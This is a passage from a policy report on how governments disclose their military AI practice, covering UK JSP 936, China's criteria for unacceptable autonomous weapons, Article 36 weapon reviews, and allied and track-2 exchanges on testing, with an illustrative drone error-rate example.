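JSP 936 requires teams to set out, for every agreed use of a system, where humans are involved and who is accountable. Every British weapon that uses AI should therefore have its own account of what "context-appropriate" means in practice, but outsiders cannot read these accounts. Drone Wars UK, a campaign group, calls the ministry's claims about AI weapons "vague to the point of meaninglessness", according to Computer Weekly. That goes slightly too far given the requirement, but the campaigners are right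 that nobody outside can predict how the policy will work.

### Approval by risk

JSP 936 is more informative about who approves the use of AI. Officials give each use a risk rating, which determines who must approve it. The main branches of the ministry handle minor and moderate risks. Major risks need defence-wide oversight, for example from the committees that approve requirements and investments. Severe and critical risks go to the second permanent secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants, or, in exceptional cases, to ministers.

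Because this system is based on risk rather than the class of weapon, it also covers software that Directive 3000.09 leaves out. It applies to both target-recognition software and tools that suggest courses of action. Britain has ambitious plans for such software. *The UK's Digital Targeting Web*, a November 2026 paper from the London think tank RUSI, describes a project to connect sensors, decision-makers and weapons across the armed forces.

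The weak point is the rating, because teams rate the risk that would remain if their safeguards worked as intended. For example, engineers who believe that a geographical limit will keep the drone away from fishing grounds would rate the danger to trawlers assuming the limit holds. A confident team could therefore move a dangerous system to a lower level of approval.

A foreign analyst cannot check how easily this happens, because Part 2 of JSP 936, which contains the toolkit for assessing ethical risk, is not public, according to *Supporting Resources*, a page for teams that develop AI for the ministry. A rival can learn who must approve a severe risk but not how the ministry decides that a risk is severe. This is the most revealing gap in the British documents, since the ministry could probably publish the criteria without disclosing details of any weapon.

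The Ministry of Defence has described how it tests AI models but has not published results or pass marks. Teams must set performance targets and show that the model meets them, with greater confidence where failure would be more dangerous. A separate team verifies the model. The ministry acknowledges that engineers may be unable to explain a model's individual decisions, so it relies on tests of overall performance.

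The ministry also openly accepts that some AI systems cannot meet some of the requirements, and it allows "tailoring" if teams assess and manage the extra risk. In the United States, the deputy secretary of defense must approve a waiver, but Part 1 of JSP 936 does not name a particular official who must approve tailoring. The ministry declines to list which systems comply because, it says, compliance depends on how a system does its job and not on what the job is. The reasoning is sound, but it leaves foreign readers without a named example of a compliant system.

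### China's "unacceptable" weapons and a Chinese drone

China's 2022 paper divides autonomous weapons into unacceptable ones, which states would ban, and acceptable ones, which they would regulate. It gives five basic characteristics of an unacceptable weapon, and proposes that states consider a ban on weapons with all five:

1. **Lethality:** it carries enough payload to kill.
2. **Autonomy:** no human intervenes or has control during the entire task.
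3. **Impossibility of termination:** once it has started, nobody can stop it.
4. **Indiscriminate killing:** it kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
5. **Evolution:** it learns by itself and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

An acceptable weapon may be highly autonomous, but it is always under human control, people can suspend it at any time, and it complies with the laws of war.

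The proposed ban would cover only weapons that have all five characteristics. A Chinese navy drone over the strait that finds, selects and attacks warships without asking anyone would have just one of them. It carries a missile, so it is lethal, but it lacks the other four. Human control is not entirely absent, because an officer ashore chose the patrol area and is watching the video. The officer can also order the drone home, so termination is possible. The drone is not indiscriminate, because it attacks only warships, and it does not evolve on its own, because its software stays the same between updates.

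The frigate then jams the radio link. Nobody can now stop the drone, so it has the third characteristic. Whether it also has the second depends on what "the entire process" means, since an officer did control the first half of the flight. Either way, it stays outside the ban because it still discriminates between targets and does not learn. But it no longer meets the paper's description of an acceptable weapon, which people must be able to suspend at any time. Jamming gives engineers a strong reason to build weapons like this, but the paper has no category for them.

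A frigate captain with a Chinese drone overhead would learn almost nothing about it from China's proposal. China does not state that its navy sorts weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones, and it names no weapon of either kind. It argues that each country should decide on its own measures for acceptable weapons. The captain cannot even infer that the drone has a recall function, because China proposed what all states' weapons should have and did not declare what its own fleet carries.

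The paper is better evidence about Chinese diplomacy. The ban would constrain China little, since a weapon that kills regardless of target is little use to the side that launches it, and the laws of war already forbid indiscriminate attacks. China explains that general prohibitions might undermine countries' legitimate defence. The paper also covers only armed platforms, which excludes reconnaissance drones and, by implication, software that proposes targets. A planner could reasonably expect China to keep open the option of weapons that select their own targets, and to describe them as under human control.

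*China's position on autonomous weapons*, a forum post, quotes a study whose researchers considered the Chinese threshold extremely high. The Chinese delegates they interviewed did not consider the definition narrow. They thought that weapons with no human oversight could soon exist, especially in technologically advanced countries such as the United States. If the delegates were sincere, the five characteristics can be read more charitably, as describing what Chinese officials fear from others more than what they plan to build.

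China's later texts add little. China's *Working paper* (2025) says little about AI, partly because it covers the whole UN convention on conventional weapons, including landmines. It supports compliance with international law and "information exchange" but does not mention the two categories. The arms control white paper that Beijing published in the same month is also a statement of position to the world, not an order to the armed forces. The 2022 paper was more practical and supported exchanges through case studies and scenario workshops. A foreign government could take up that offer by asking Chinese officers how they would classify the jammed drone.

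### Learning from the battlefield instead

When governments publish little about their military AI, outsiders learn about it from strikes, leaks and reporters. Russia reportedly uses Lancet drones with computer vision to strike Ukrainian targets autonomously, but the Financial Times found the level of human involvement unclear. Russian officials could argue that a soldier who launches a drone is involved in its operation, so the drone doesn't meet Russia's definition of an autonomous weapon. *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) reports that a fully autonomous Russian drone killed three Ukrainian civilians in July 2026. This was reportedly the first documented case of its kind in the war.

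Friendly governments can be just as uncertain about the cause of an incident. Two Ukrainian drones hit an oil facility in Latvia on 7 May 2026, and Ukraine blamed Russian electronic interference. The Financial Times reported that the Latvian military discussed another theory, in which the drones had locked on to the wrong facility by themselves.

*Through a Glass, Darkly* (Marijan, 2025) points out that Israel has provided little information about how its targeting software works. After journalists reported that its forces had used a system called Lavender to help choose targets in Gaza, Israel denied the allegations and maintained that AI does not select targets without human involvement. Its military said in 2024 that its directives require analysts to examine targets independently, but did not publish those directives.

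David Kovar, a specialist with US defence contracts, gave a different account in The National's *Data-driven deaths* (2025). He said the Israelis "really weren't putting humans in the loop" to check whether targets were legitimate. Without access to the directives, outsiders cannot tell whether the practice Kovar described broke Israeli rules or complied with them.

### Whether open societies gain from publishing alone

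Marijan writes that democracies disclose more about their weapons than authoritarian states do, though democracies vary, as Israel shows. Britain has published which officials approve a critical risk, which steps are compulsory and when teams may depart from them, while the comparable Chinese material consists of five characteristics and some general principles.

This imbalance could be a military disadvantage. A force that knows its enemy insists on human involvement has a reason to attack the radio links that make it possible, or to fight faster than people can approve shots. The imbalance could also turn officials against their own rules. Carns told the Financial Times that Britain must be able to take the human out of the loop "because our adversaries won't care" about keeping one in it.

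Britain has probably lost little military advantage by publishing. The ministry withheld the toolkit, the pass marks and the names of compliant systems, and a rival could think of jamming a drone without reading JSP 936. The complaint about reciprocity is harder to answer, because there is no sign that China or Russia has published more in response. China's 2025 paper, which came a year after JSP 936, disclosed less than its 2022 paper.

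Defenders of publication reply that it sets a standard for others, though the evidence for this is modest. Afina writes in *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance*, a UNIDIR report, that states that attended regional consultations in 2025 reported new AI strategies and defence frameworks. But Afina credits the dialogue rather than the example of any country's published policy.

Britain's text affects allies and suppliers more directly. Before British forces use foreign-made AI, officials must satisfy themselves that it meets British policy, so anyone who wants to sell or lend them a system has a practical reason to read the rules, while China does not.

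Publishing a policy also puts pressure on a government to follow it, and the Carns interview is evidence for this too. After arguing for the option of removing the human, he insisted that his views were consistent with government policy and that Britain would stick to its "strict rules". The newspaper could compare his words with the 2022 policy and the 2024 statement to the UN. A reporter questioning a Russian minister would have much less published material for such a comparison.

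Other critics can use the published rules in the same way. Cole and Wilkinson want mandatory testing and more openness about how Britain applies its policy. Overton (2026), in *Autonomous military targeting*, criticises the ministry for failing to record civilian harm. Without such records, nobody can tell whether human involvement is protecting civilians.

The discipline has limits because the phrase Carns has to respect can be interpreted so broadly. Legal experts told the Financial Times that no British commitment explicitly bans removing humans from targeting decisions. Pressure to loosen the rules is also growing. In February 2026 the government began a review of how it regulates uncrewed and autonomous systems. In June the defence secretary urged staff to adopt AI faster than Britain's adversaries, in a letter the Ministry of Defence published as *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI)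 at the heart of UK Defence* (2026). JSP 936 was due for review by November.

If ministers openly rewrite Britain's 2022 policy, foreign armed forces will notice at once. But officials could also leave the text unchanged and gradually accept less human involvement in British weapons as "context-appropriate". Voters, allies and rivals would then be unable to see the change by reading the policy.

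## Sharing how new weapons are legally reviewed

Phrases such as "context-appropriate human involvement" don't specify which weapons a government will accept. Military lawyers review each new weapon to answer the narrower question of whether its use would be legal. Their files describe what the weapon does, how it performed in trials and what limits apply to it, which is much of what the captain in the strait would like to know. Several governments now explain how they conduct these reviews, but only the Netherlands routinely publishes its findings.

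### What Article 36 requires

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". It applies to the protocol's more than 170 parties, including China and Russia. While governments were drafting the protocol in the 1970s, some proposed an international mechanism to assess new weapons. The idea won little support, according to a post by Goussac and Liivoja (2025) in the *CyCon 2025 Series* of the Lieber Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy. Each state therefore judges its own weapons.

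The article does not specify who should conduct the review, what evidence they need or what form the result should take. International law also does not oblige a state to publish the outcome, as Boddens Hosang (2024) points out in the Lieber Institute's *AWS Legal Review Series*, drawing on experience as head of international law at the Dutch defence ministry. Article 84 of the protocol does require parties to share the laws and regulations they adopt to apply it. *Side event shines a light on the benefits of voluntary information sharing* (2024), by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), reports that an official of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) reminded governments of this duty in October 2024. The duty could cover a decree that sets up a review committee, but it does not cover the committee's findings.

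The United States and Israel have not joined the protocol. The Pentagon has required legal reviews as a matter of policy since 1974, and Israel also conducts them. But the United States denies that Article 36 reflects customary law, which would bind it even though it has not joined (Buchan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*).

Few states are known to conduct reviews. The best recent estimate is around 20, which the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, gave in April 2024 while warning that the number is hard to establish (UNODA, 2024). Buchan's article, published two years later, still relied on a 2019 count of fewer than 20. The total may since have risen, as Estonia and Finland have formalised their procedures and France has issued instructions for its reviewers (Liivoja, 2024). Even so, nearly nine in ten parties to the protocol are not known to review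 their weapons.

### A drone goes before the lawyers

The UK Ministry of Defence's *UK Weapon Reviews* (2016) sets out Britain's review procedure in a few pages, which makes it easy to follow. The procedure would apply, for example, if the Royal Navy wanted to buy a drone that finds, selects and attacks warships by itself.

The lawyers first decide whether the purchase needs a review. If they conclude that it doesn't, as they might for a tactical radio, they record their reasons in a "non-review". The drone needs a review because it is plainly a weapon. Britain also treats software that processes target data as a means of warfare, so it would review that software even if the navy bought it separately.

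American legal reviews, like Directive 3000.09, could miss decision-support software because Pentagon policy requires the reviews only for weapons and weapon systems. Buchan argues that decision-support systems that help identify targets, including Israel's Lavender, are means of warfare and need review, while software that maps terrain does not. This distinction is sensible because a list of proposed targets affects who is attacked as directly as a missile's guidance does.

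One British lawyer follows the drone throughout its development, advising when the ministry commits money to developing the capability, when it commits to buying a particular model and when the finished drone enters service. The procurement team must hand over trial data, including live-firing results and computer modelling, as soon as it has them. The lawyer lists these documents in footnotes so that later readers can see what the conclusion was based on.

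The legal questions are much the same from country to country. According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017), American reviewers ask whether the weapon's intended use is calculated to cause superfluous injury, whether the weapon is inherently indiscriminate and whether it belongs to a prohibited class. If the drone carries an ordinary anti-ship missile, the questions about injury and prohibited classes are easy to answer. It is harder to determine whether the drone can distinguish a warship from a trawler well enough for its owners to direct it at military targets.

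The lawyer then sends a draft to the procurement team, which checks that it describes the technology correctly. A second lawyer examines the advice and both sign it. If troops need a weapon urgently, the lawyers can advise orally and write the full review later.

Reviewers often approve a weapon only on conditions. The Dutch commission can approve a weapon with or without conditions, or reject it, and by 2017 it had approved very few without conditions. Dutch commanders put these conditions into operating instructions or orders that bind the whole force. Belgian reviewers recommended safe firing distances for non-lethal projectiles based on tests of how they affect the human body.

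Lawyers might insist that an operator supervise the drone and that it stay away from fishing grounds. Buchan similarly suggests limiting AI systems to defensive use, stable surroundings or constant human control if their engineers cannot show that they are explainable, predictable and secure. If such limits would not work, the reviewer may have to reject the system.

A condition on a weapon's use is useful only if the crew knows about it. American reviewers cannot impose conditions on their own, so they advise others to write them into training or rules of engagement.

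### When the software changes

Britain reviews a system again after any change in its use or capability, and Switzerland does so when a modification alters a weapon's performance or intended use. These rules are easy to apply when engineers fit a new missile but harder to apply to software.

Suppose the manufacturer updates the drone's ship-recognition software every month. One version finds more warships in haze but also mistakes more trawlers for warships. The drone's missile and mission stay the same, so nobody would notice the difference without testing. The navy therefore has to test every version before it can decide whether a new review is due.

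Buchan thinks Article 36 calls for a new review only after a material change. Modifying a tool that defends a state's own networks so that it attacks an enemy's would require one, but making a drone lighter to save fuel would not. An instruction that the Australian Department of Defence released under freedom-of-information law likewise requires review of "materially modified" weapons. But Australia's 2024 guide, which Buchan quotes, extends the review of autonomous weapons across their whole life, including their time in service. Copeland (2024), in the Lieber Institute series, divides this work into three stages: telling designers what the law requires, determining whether the weapon is legal before it is used in war, and monitoring it during use.

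Buchan may have the better reading of the word "new" in Article 36, but the Australian approach suits software better, especially when a weapon continues to learn in service and its behaviour can change without anyone modifying it. Dutch and Swedish reviews begin when an agency asks for one, and no agency would know to ask after such a change. The Dutch commission can partly remedy this by approving a weapon on condition that it returns for review after a set time. A navy could also switch off learning before the drone left port, so that the crew used the version the lawyers had examined.

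Lawyers also need different evidence for such weapons. In 2017 Germany required a technical description that covered a weapon's reliability and remaining risks. The Netherlands did not usually consider reliability in its legal reviews, because procurement staff already checked it to protect Dutch personnel. That division of labour makes sense for a shell that might fail to explode, but less sense for the drone, because how often the drone mistakes trawlers for warships directly affects whether its use is lawful.

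Buchan warns that even a very good test record is not enough if nobody can explain how a system distinguishes civilians from combatants, because its success may be "more luck than judgement". This goes too far where trials closely match the conditions of use, since a long record of correct decisions is evidence even without an explanation. But the warning is fair where conditions differ, for example if the training data left out a type of vessel, or if an enemy alters a school bus so that the software takes it for a military vehicle. A lawyer therefore needs to know where and against what the testers tried the weapon, as well as its score. Manufacturers often hold these data, and Goussac and Liivoja found that contracts and proprietary claims can prevent the government from getting them.

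### What governments have exchanged

A government can disclose that it has a review procedure, explain its method or publish its findings on a named weapon. Disclosing that a procedure exists carries little risk. The Netherlands did so in 2014 by publishing the decree that established its current commission, *Besluit houdende instelling van de Adviescommissie Internationaal Recht en Conventioneel Wapengebruik* (2014), in its official gazette, the Staatscourant. A foreign planner could learn from the decree that the commission advises the defence minister on acquiring, possessing and using conventional weapons, but not how it reaches its conclusions.

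Most of the exchange has been about how to conduct reviews. In 2006, the ICRC published *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons, Means and Methods of Warfare*, and for many years governments had few other public resources to consult. The guide recommended that reviewers draw on legal, military, medical, technical and environmental experts. The ICRC was updating it in 2016, and in April 2024 still described the new edition as upcoming.

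Governments began to meet about weapons reviews in 2015, when Britain brought fourteen states together for what it called the first international forum on them. In 2017 the Netherlands and Switzerland submitted a joint paper to the UN talks on autonomous weapons that explained the review process and encouraged states to share their experience. The paper includes some practical guidance, for example that reviewers of a missile system should also consider any targeting sensor built into it. Argentina and Australia submitted detailed papers of their own. In 2022 Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Britain and the United States proposed a set of principles and good practices that also covered reviews.

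SIPRI's compendium, published in December 2017, made national review procedures easier to compare. Boulanin and Verbruggen sent governments a questionnaire and summarised the procedures of nine countries. The answers show that countries use the word "review" for a wide range of procedures.

| | Who reviews | Effect of the result | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Belgium** | Defence ministry commission | Advisory, but usually followed | Officials who need to know |
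| **Germany** | Defence ministry steering group | Binding unless overruled | Depends on the case |
| **Netherlands** | Commission advising the minister | Binding once the minister decides | Officials who need to know; since 2020, mostly public |
| **New Zealand** | Director of Defence Legal Services | Binding | Officials; the public may apply |
| **Sweden** | Independent expert delegation | Not legally binding | The public may request unclassified documents |
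| **United States** | Lawyers in the armed services and other Pentagon bodies | No purchase unless legal requirements are met | Classified |

Australia has since organised most of the meetings. The first, in Sydney in March 2023, produced a list of 30 "elements of possible good practice" (Sanders and Cavdarski, *State Submissions on the Legal Review of AWS and Possible Good Practices*, Lieber Institute, 2024). Officials from eight states attended the second in April 2024. Australia submitted a paper on the meetings to the UN talks that August (UNODA document list). At a third meeting, in Geneva in March 2025, officials again presented their national practices (*Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2025).

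In 2025, Goussac, Liivoja and four colleagues were preparing a fuller text, *Good Practices in the Legal Review of Weapons*, based on governments' submissions and consultations with experts. It would give reviewers a common reference but would not bind any government. The UN's disarmament office also announced an online portal where states could share policies and lessons from their reviews. In late 2024, the office expected to open it in 2025.

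Armed forces rarely share more than their methods for reviewing weapons. Lawyers at the US Department of Defense often share reviews with colleagues elsewhere in the department, and the department can give foreign buyers some information from a review when it exports a weapon, but the records are classified. The British Ministry of Defence wrote in 2016 that national security would always limit openness, because reviews deal with classified details of how weapons perform.

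The Netherlands is the main exception. Until 2019 the Dutch commission kept its opinions from the public because they contained operational and commercial information, though the government was willing to share the commission's work with other governments. In 2020 the commission advised the minister to release almost all its past opinions, with redactions where necessary, and to publish new ones whenever possible. The opinions are now on the government's website, in Dutch.

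Boddens Hosang argues that much of the supposedly secret material was already public, because armed forces deploy their weapons in plain view, manufacturers advertise them and specialist magazines describe them. A review covers the weapon itself, not plans to use it in a particular operation, and officials can put sensitive details in a classified annex. Boddens Hosang is the commission's secretary and so is hardly a neutral judge of the policy, but the Dutch experience weakens the claim that publishing any finding must endanger security.

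It is less clear that the Dutch approach would work for military AI. A government that buys an American drone may be unable to publish details that US export rules protect. A drone's error rate is also more useful to an enemy than the fact that the navy owns it. Boddens Hosang gives no example of a published opinion on an autonomous weapon, and publishing one would be a harder test of the policy.

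### Whether shared procedures build confidence

Goussac and Liivoja argue that governments can build confidence by explaining how they review weapons, even when they cannot reveal the results. Practice among friendly states gives this some support. Dutch reviewers can rely on a foreign government's assessment if that government explains its reasons or has earned their trust in earlier dealings. New Zealand takes other states' reviews into account, and Belgium may use their test results. Officials in these countries can better judge how far to rely on a foreign review if they know how the other country conducts it. Britain is more cautious and reviews every weapon itself, even one that an ally has already approved, because states have different legal obligations and interpret shared ones differently.

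The meetings have not tested whether such exchanges reassure rivals. The eight states that met in Sydney in 2024 were Australia, New Zealand, Norway, Singapore, Sweden, Switzerland, Britain and the United States. *Advancing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Wolf, Sanders and colleagues, 2024) calls them a community of "like-minded" states. None of them needed reassurance that another would not attack it. China and Russia did not attend, and neither appears in SIPRI's compendium.

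The effect on diplomacy has also been modest. Sanders and Cavdarski examined written submissions to the UN talks from 2013 to 2023 and found that governments' positions on legal reviews had developed little. Liivoja is more optimistic and suggests that the talks encouraged the new procedures in Estonia, Finland and France, but acknowledges that this is hard to prove. Both could be right, since officials at home may improve their procedures while diplomats repeat old positions. Still, Liivoja's examples are evidence only that more states are organising reviews, which doesn't mean they trust each other more.

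Sceptics have good reason to doubt that reviews can reassure anyone, because the government that wants a weapon also decides whether it is legal, using its own interpretation of the law. Some UN delegations were especially suspicious because the strongest advocates of reviews at first opposed any new treaty on autonomous weapons.

A more basic problem is that the captain in the strait would not know whether a drone might fire by mistake in peacetime, even if it had passed its legal review. Warships are lawful targets in war, so a drone designed to sink them could pass without difficulty. The trial results and conditions of approval might help the captain judge the risk, but most governments withhold these parts of the review.

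A published method is more useful after something has gone wrong. Suppose the British drone sinks a trawler and the ministry announces that the drone had passed a legal review. Because Britain has published its procedure, reporters and foreign diplomats can ask whether the lawyers reviewed the software version on board, which trials they listed in their footnotes, and whether two lawyers signed the review. The ministry could refuse to answer on security grounds, and no foreign government could force it to answer. But if it lied, the lawyers, the procurement team or its own records could expose the lie.

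Shared procedures, like Britain's published policy, therefore mainly help hold a government to its word. They would do little to calm a confrontation in the strait, where the captain has to judge the drone before any incident. Sanders and Cavdarski describe the role of reviews in building confidence as "important—albeit limited", which seems right for allies but seems to overstate how much reviews build confidence between rivals.

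Governments unwilling to follow the Dutch could still publish totals. The Netherlands told SIPRI that it had approved very few weapons without conditions. This gave outsiders a reason to think that its commission does more than rubber-stamp requests, and it revealed nothing about any particular weapon. Other states could report each year how many systems their lawyers approved, restricted or rejected, and how many of their software updates led to a new review. Rivals could not check the numbers, but if a navy reported fifty updates and no new reviews, they could ask why none of the updates had led to one.

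## Exchanging test and evaluation practice

Testers have to find out what a software update changed before lawyers can decide whether it needs a new review. Test records are the best evidence of how a military AI system behaves, so both a nervous neighbour and an enemy looking for weaknesses would want to read them. Some close allies run trials together and watch each other's systems come under attack. Experts from rival states have agreed unofficially on how to test such systems, but their governments have exchanged very little.

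### What testing produces

Testers start from requirements, which state what a system must do, where and how reliably. For the drone over the strait, one requirement might be to tell warships from trawlers at five kilometres. The testers choose conditions such as daylight, haze or jamming, run trials and count the failures. They should also include cases that were not in the software's training data, such as an unfamiliar type of vessel or a warship disguised as a freighter. Then they test whether an operator notices a wrong identification in time to stop the attack.

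Test results for military AI go out of date faster than those for a gun or an engine, because some machine-learning systems keep changing as they take in new data, according to Breaking Defense's *NATO updates AI strategy for the age of ChatGPT* (2024). The results also have to reach the people who rely on the systems. For example, a drone crew may trust its drone in haze if nobody has told them it performs poorly there. *Human-centred test and evaluation of military AI* (Helmer et al., 2024), a summary of a panel at a summit in Seoul, describes this communication as key to decisions about risk.

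These records differ greatly in how much they would help an enemy.

| What testers record | Example for the drone | Help to an enemy |
|---|---|---|
| **Method** | How many trials to run and how to count errors | Little, because any navy could use it |
| **Requirements** | Tell warships from trawlers at five kilometres | Some, because they show the intended use |
| **Overall failure rate** | Wrong about 2% of ships | Some, because it shows roughly how good the drone is |
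| **Operator performance** | The pilot needs eight seconds to reject a false target | Much, because it shows how to overload the pilot |
| **Failures by condition, or outside the training data** | Wrong about 20% of ships in haze with a low sun | Most, because it shows when and how to fool the drone |

The order is approximate because a description of test methods can also expose a weakness. If a navy published its test conditions and none included a low sun, an enemy would first try attacking when the sun was low.

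### An error rate of 2 per cent

Suppose the navy tests the drone's recognition software on 10,000 images of ships, and the software mislabels 200. To keep the sums simple, assume that half the images in each kind of weather show warships and half show trawlers, and that the software is wrong equally often about both.

| Weather | Images | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear daylight | 8,000 | 40 | 0.5% |
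| Haze | 1,500 | 60 | 4% |
| Haze with a low sun | 500 | 100 | 20% |
| **All weather** | **10,000** | **200** | **2%** |

An enemy who learns only that the drone misjudges about one ship in fifty overall cannot do much with that figure. With the full table of test results, the enemy would send its warships through the strait on hazy mornings just after dawn, when the software mistakes one warship in five for a trawler, forty times the rate in clear daylight. The enemy could keep doing this until the navy noticed and retrained the software.

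The navy could explain its method without giving any of this away. It could advise a rival to test each kind of weather separately, to look at the worst result as well as the average, and to run enough trials. If a system makes no errors in *n* independent trials, testers can be about 95% confident that its true error rate is below 3/*n*. To show that a drone has an error rate below 1 in 1,000, they need about 3,000 trials without an error. Sharing this rule reveals nothing about the navy's own drone because the rule applies to any drone.

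A rival also needs to know the test method to interpret any figure the navy does release. The 2% error rate depends on the testers having taken four-fifths of their images in clear daylight. If winter conditions in the strait were 40% clear, 40% hazy and 20% hazy with a low sun, the same software would be wrong 5.8% of the time.

The mix of ships matters even more. Suppose 100 warships and 9,900 trawlers pass through the strait, and the error rate is 2%. The software correctly reports 98 warships, but it also reports 198 trawlers as warships, so about two thirds of the ships it reports as warships are trawlers. A neighbouring government told that the drone was "98% accurate" would badly misjudge the danger to its fishermen, even though the figure is correct.

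This is a good reason to agree on common measures before exchanging any numbers. *Trust by Design?* (Marijan 2025) reports a proposal for technical working groups in which states would agree on definitions and standards, so that they measure reliability in similar ways. Such a group could decide, for example, that a state quoting an error rate should also give the mix of ships it was measured on. A neighbour could then interpret the figure without learning in which weather the software makes more errors.

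### What allies exchange

The AI Partnership for Defense is a forum in which 16 defence institutions compare their practice on data and AI. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) hosts the forum, which dates from 2020, and calls its members "like-minded" (CDAO, 2025). According to CDAO, the seventh meeting, which Norway co-hosted online in June 2023, dealt with data quality, and the ninth, in April 2024, covered acquisition and partnerships. At the eleventh, on 25 June 2025, members presented examples of how they use AI, including what had gone well and badly with autonomy. These topics bear on testing, but the published summaries contain no test results and mention no agreed test standard.

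By early December 2026 there was no public sign of a twelfth meeting. The Pentagon had meanwhile moved the host office into its research and engineering branch, and some analysts warned that this could bury its work on AI, according to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026). Andrew Mapes, a senior official there, said the move was helping the office work faster. Officials may have held a later meeting without publicising it, but there is no good evidence that the partnership was active in 2026.

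NATO has tried to go beyond discussion and write a common standard. Its Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board, to which each member country nominates one person, helps put the alliance's principles for responsible military AI into practice. In February 2023 the board began work on a certification standard due by the end of that year, according to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Starts Work on Artificial Intelligence Certification Standard* (2023). NATO described it as a process standard, so it would certify how a team had built and checked a system but would not necessarily set a limit on how often the system could fail. NATO's own projects would have to comply, while member countries could use the board's tools if they wished.

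The board still existed in late 2026, when NATO's page *Innovation and technology*, updated on 30 November, called it the focal point for the alliance's work on responsible AI. However, McDermid wrote in *Encoded Bias*, a 2026 article for the NATO Association of Canada, that NATO was still developing its certification framework, more than two years after the deadline.

The alliance's revised AI strategy of July 2024 suggests one reason for the delay. NATO promised the main elements of an alliance-wide system for testing AI, using existing test centres, but acknowledged that it needed to know more about which testing services and skilled testers were available. Without that knowledge, NATO would find it hard to set a standard that members had the staff and laboratories to meet.

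AUKUS, the security partnership of Australia, Britain and the United States, has gone much further. On 28 April 2023 the three countries flew drones together at Upavon airfield in England. They retrained AI models in flight and used each other's models on their own drones, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS partners demonstrate advanced capabilities AI trial* (2023). An ally that receives the model itself can look for errors that a test report left out.

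The next trial took place in South Australia in late 2023, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS trials artificial intelligence in robotic vehicles* (2024). American and British robotic vehicles went on missions such as scouting a route, while the Australians attacked them with electronic warfare, lasers and interference with satellite navigation. *AUKUS trial advances AI and autonomy collaboration*, a British government news story, describes the aim as finding and fixing the vehicles' vulnerabilities. The Australians could therefore learn which attacks worked against their allies' machines, the kind of result that would help an enemy most. The public learned that the vehicles had completed "a large number of missions", but not how many they had failed.

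In 2024 the AUKUS partners took drones to Project Convergence, an American-hosted exercise. Drones from each country shared the same airspace and helped human operators locate, disable and destroy targets on the ground. *AUKUS takes another step forward with real-time AI trials* lists five companies, about 500 British soldiers and government scientists from all three countries as participants. It reports a "seamless exchange of data" but gives no error rates.

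According to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *AUKUS* (2026), the three AUKUS governments signed a formal agreement in 2024 that covers this work, including evaluating and improving how dependable autonomous systems are. Another answer, in UK Parliament's *AUKUS* (2026), describes early versions of an "AI Toolbox" that will let the partners train, retrain and share models quickly.

AUKUS was active in 2026. In the Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS (Advanced Capabilities) Webinar* (2026), official David Nockels listed the previous year's trials. In July 2025 the partners ran AI on an Australian patrol aircraft for the first time, to help its crew sort through data from submarine-hunting buoys. Late that year they tested about 30 industry products off Australia's east coast. Singsit (2026), in *AUKUS partners test autonomous maritime systems off California*, reported further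 trials that October. Newsroom America's *UK Defence Firms Showcase Underwater Tech at AUKUS Maritime Big Play* (2026) describes one product shown there, software that lets underwater vehicles divide tasks among themselves when communications fail.

Nockels said that much of the work is classified, so the partners probably share far more with each other than they announce. The announcements show that the three armed forces trust each other enough to let one another attack their robots in tests, but they do not show how often those robots go wrong. *Making AUKUS Pillar 2 deliver* (2026), from the Australian think tank ASPI, argues that the partners should judge success by performance against agreed requirements rather than by the number of demonstrations. Foreign analysts should be just as wary of judging the systems by that number.

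### What experts from rival countries agreed

In December 2024, American, Chinese, Indian and European experts completed a set of 22 recommended practices for testing military AI. They had worked on it for nearly two years in a "track 2" dialogue, in which academics and former officials talk without representing their governments. Earlier meetings also included Russian participants, according to CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024).

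The full text, *AI Military Model Practices for TEVV* (test, evaluation, verification and validation), would be familiar to a British or American tester. It recommends that testers work in conditions as close as possible to those of real operations, retest a system before sending it to a different environment, and keep testing it until it is retired. It also recommends that independent "red teams" challenge the assumptions behind the system's design, and that testers find out how well operators can supervise the system under operational conditions.

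Some of the practices are vaguer than they look. For example, if a weapon's controls include generative AI, testers must keep the AI's errors within "negligible limits" and specify those limits. Two countries could both follow this rule but set very different limits.

Under the practices, states should consider publishing information about their approach to testing where national security allows. This includes their documentation standards, their policy and doctrine for designing AI systems, their legal review procedures, and the criteria they use to decide how rigorously to test safety-critical parts and how serious a possible accident would be. The experts asked for the information that helps an enemy least, leaving out any weapon's failure rate and the conditions in which it fails. This is probably why people from rival countries could agree on the list.

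They made a more ambitious proposal on accidents, that governments should consider common standards for investigating "high consequence incidents" involving military AI, including how much to disclose and whether an investigation should extend beyond the country concerned. If another country's drone sank a trawler, the trawler's government would care far more about how the incident was investigated and disclosed than about documentation standards.

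No state is publicly known to have released material in response, and CNAS names none. Britain's JSP 936, published a month earlier, and the Pentagon's directive already covered some of what the experts wanted. Both governments could also publish the risk criteria that those documents leave out, while China would have much more left to publish.

The participation of Chinese experts is still useful evidence that people on both sides can agree on how to describe good testing, though they have not agreed on what "autonomous weapon" means. It does not show that the Chinese armed forces test their weapons this way, and the American participants could not speak for the Pentagon either. The planned exchange between American and Chinese officials on testing AI models would at least involve governments.

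### Whether a safer rival is a stronger one

An armed force has reason to help a rival test its weapons because a failure in those weapons could kill members of its own force. If a software fault led a Chinese drone to mistake an American frigate's helicopter for a missile and attack it, the crew could die, and both countries would have to manage a crisis that neither intended. An armed force might therefore share its test methods even if it gets nothing in return.

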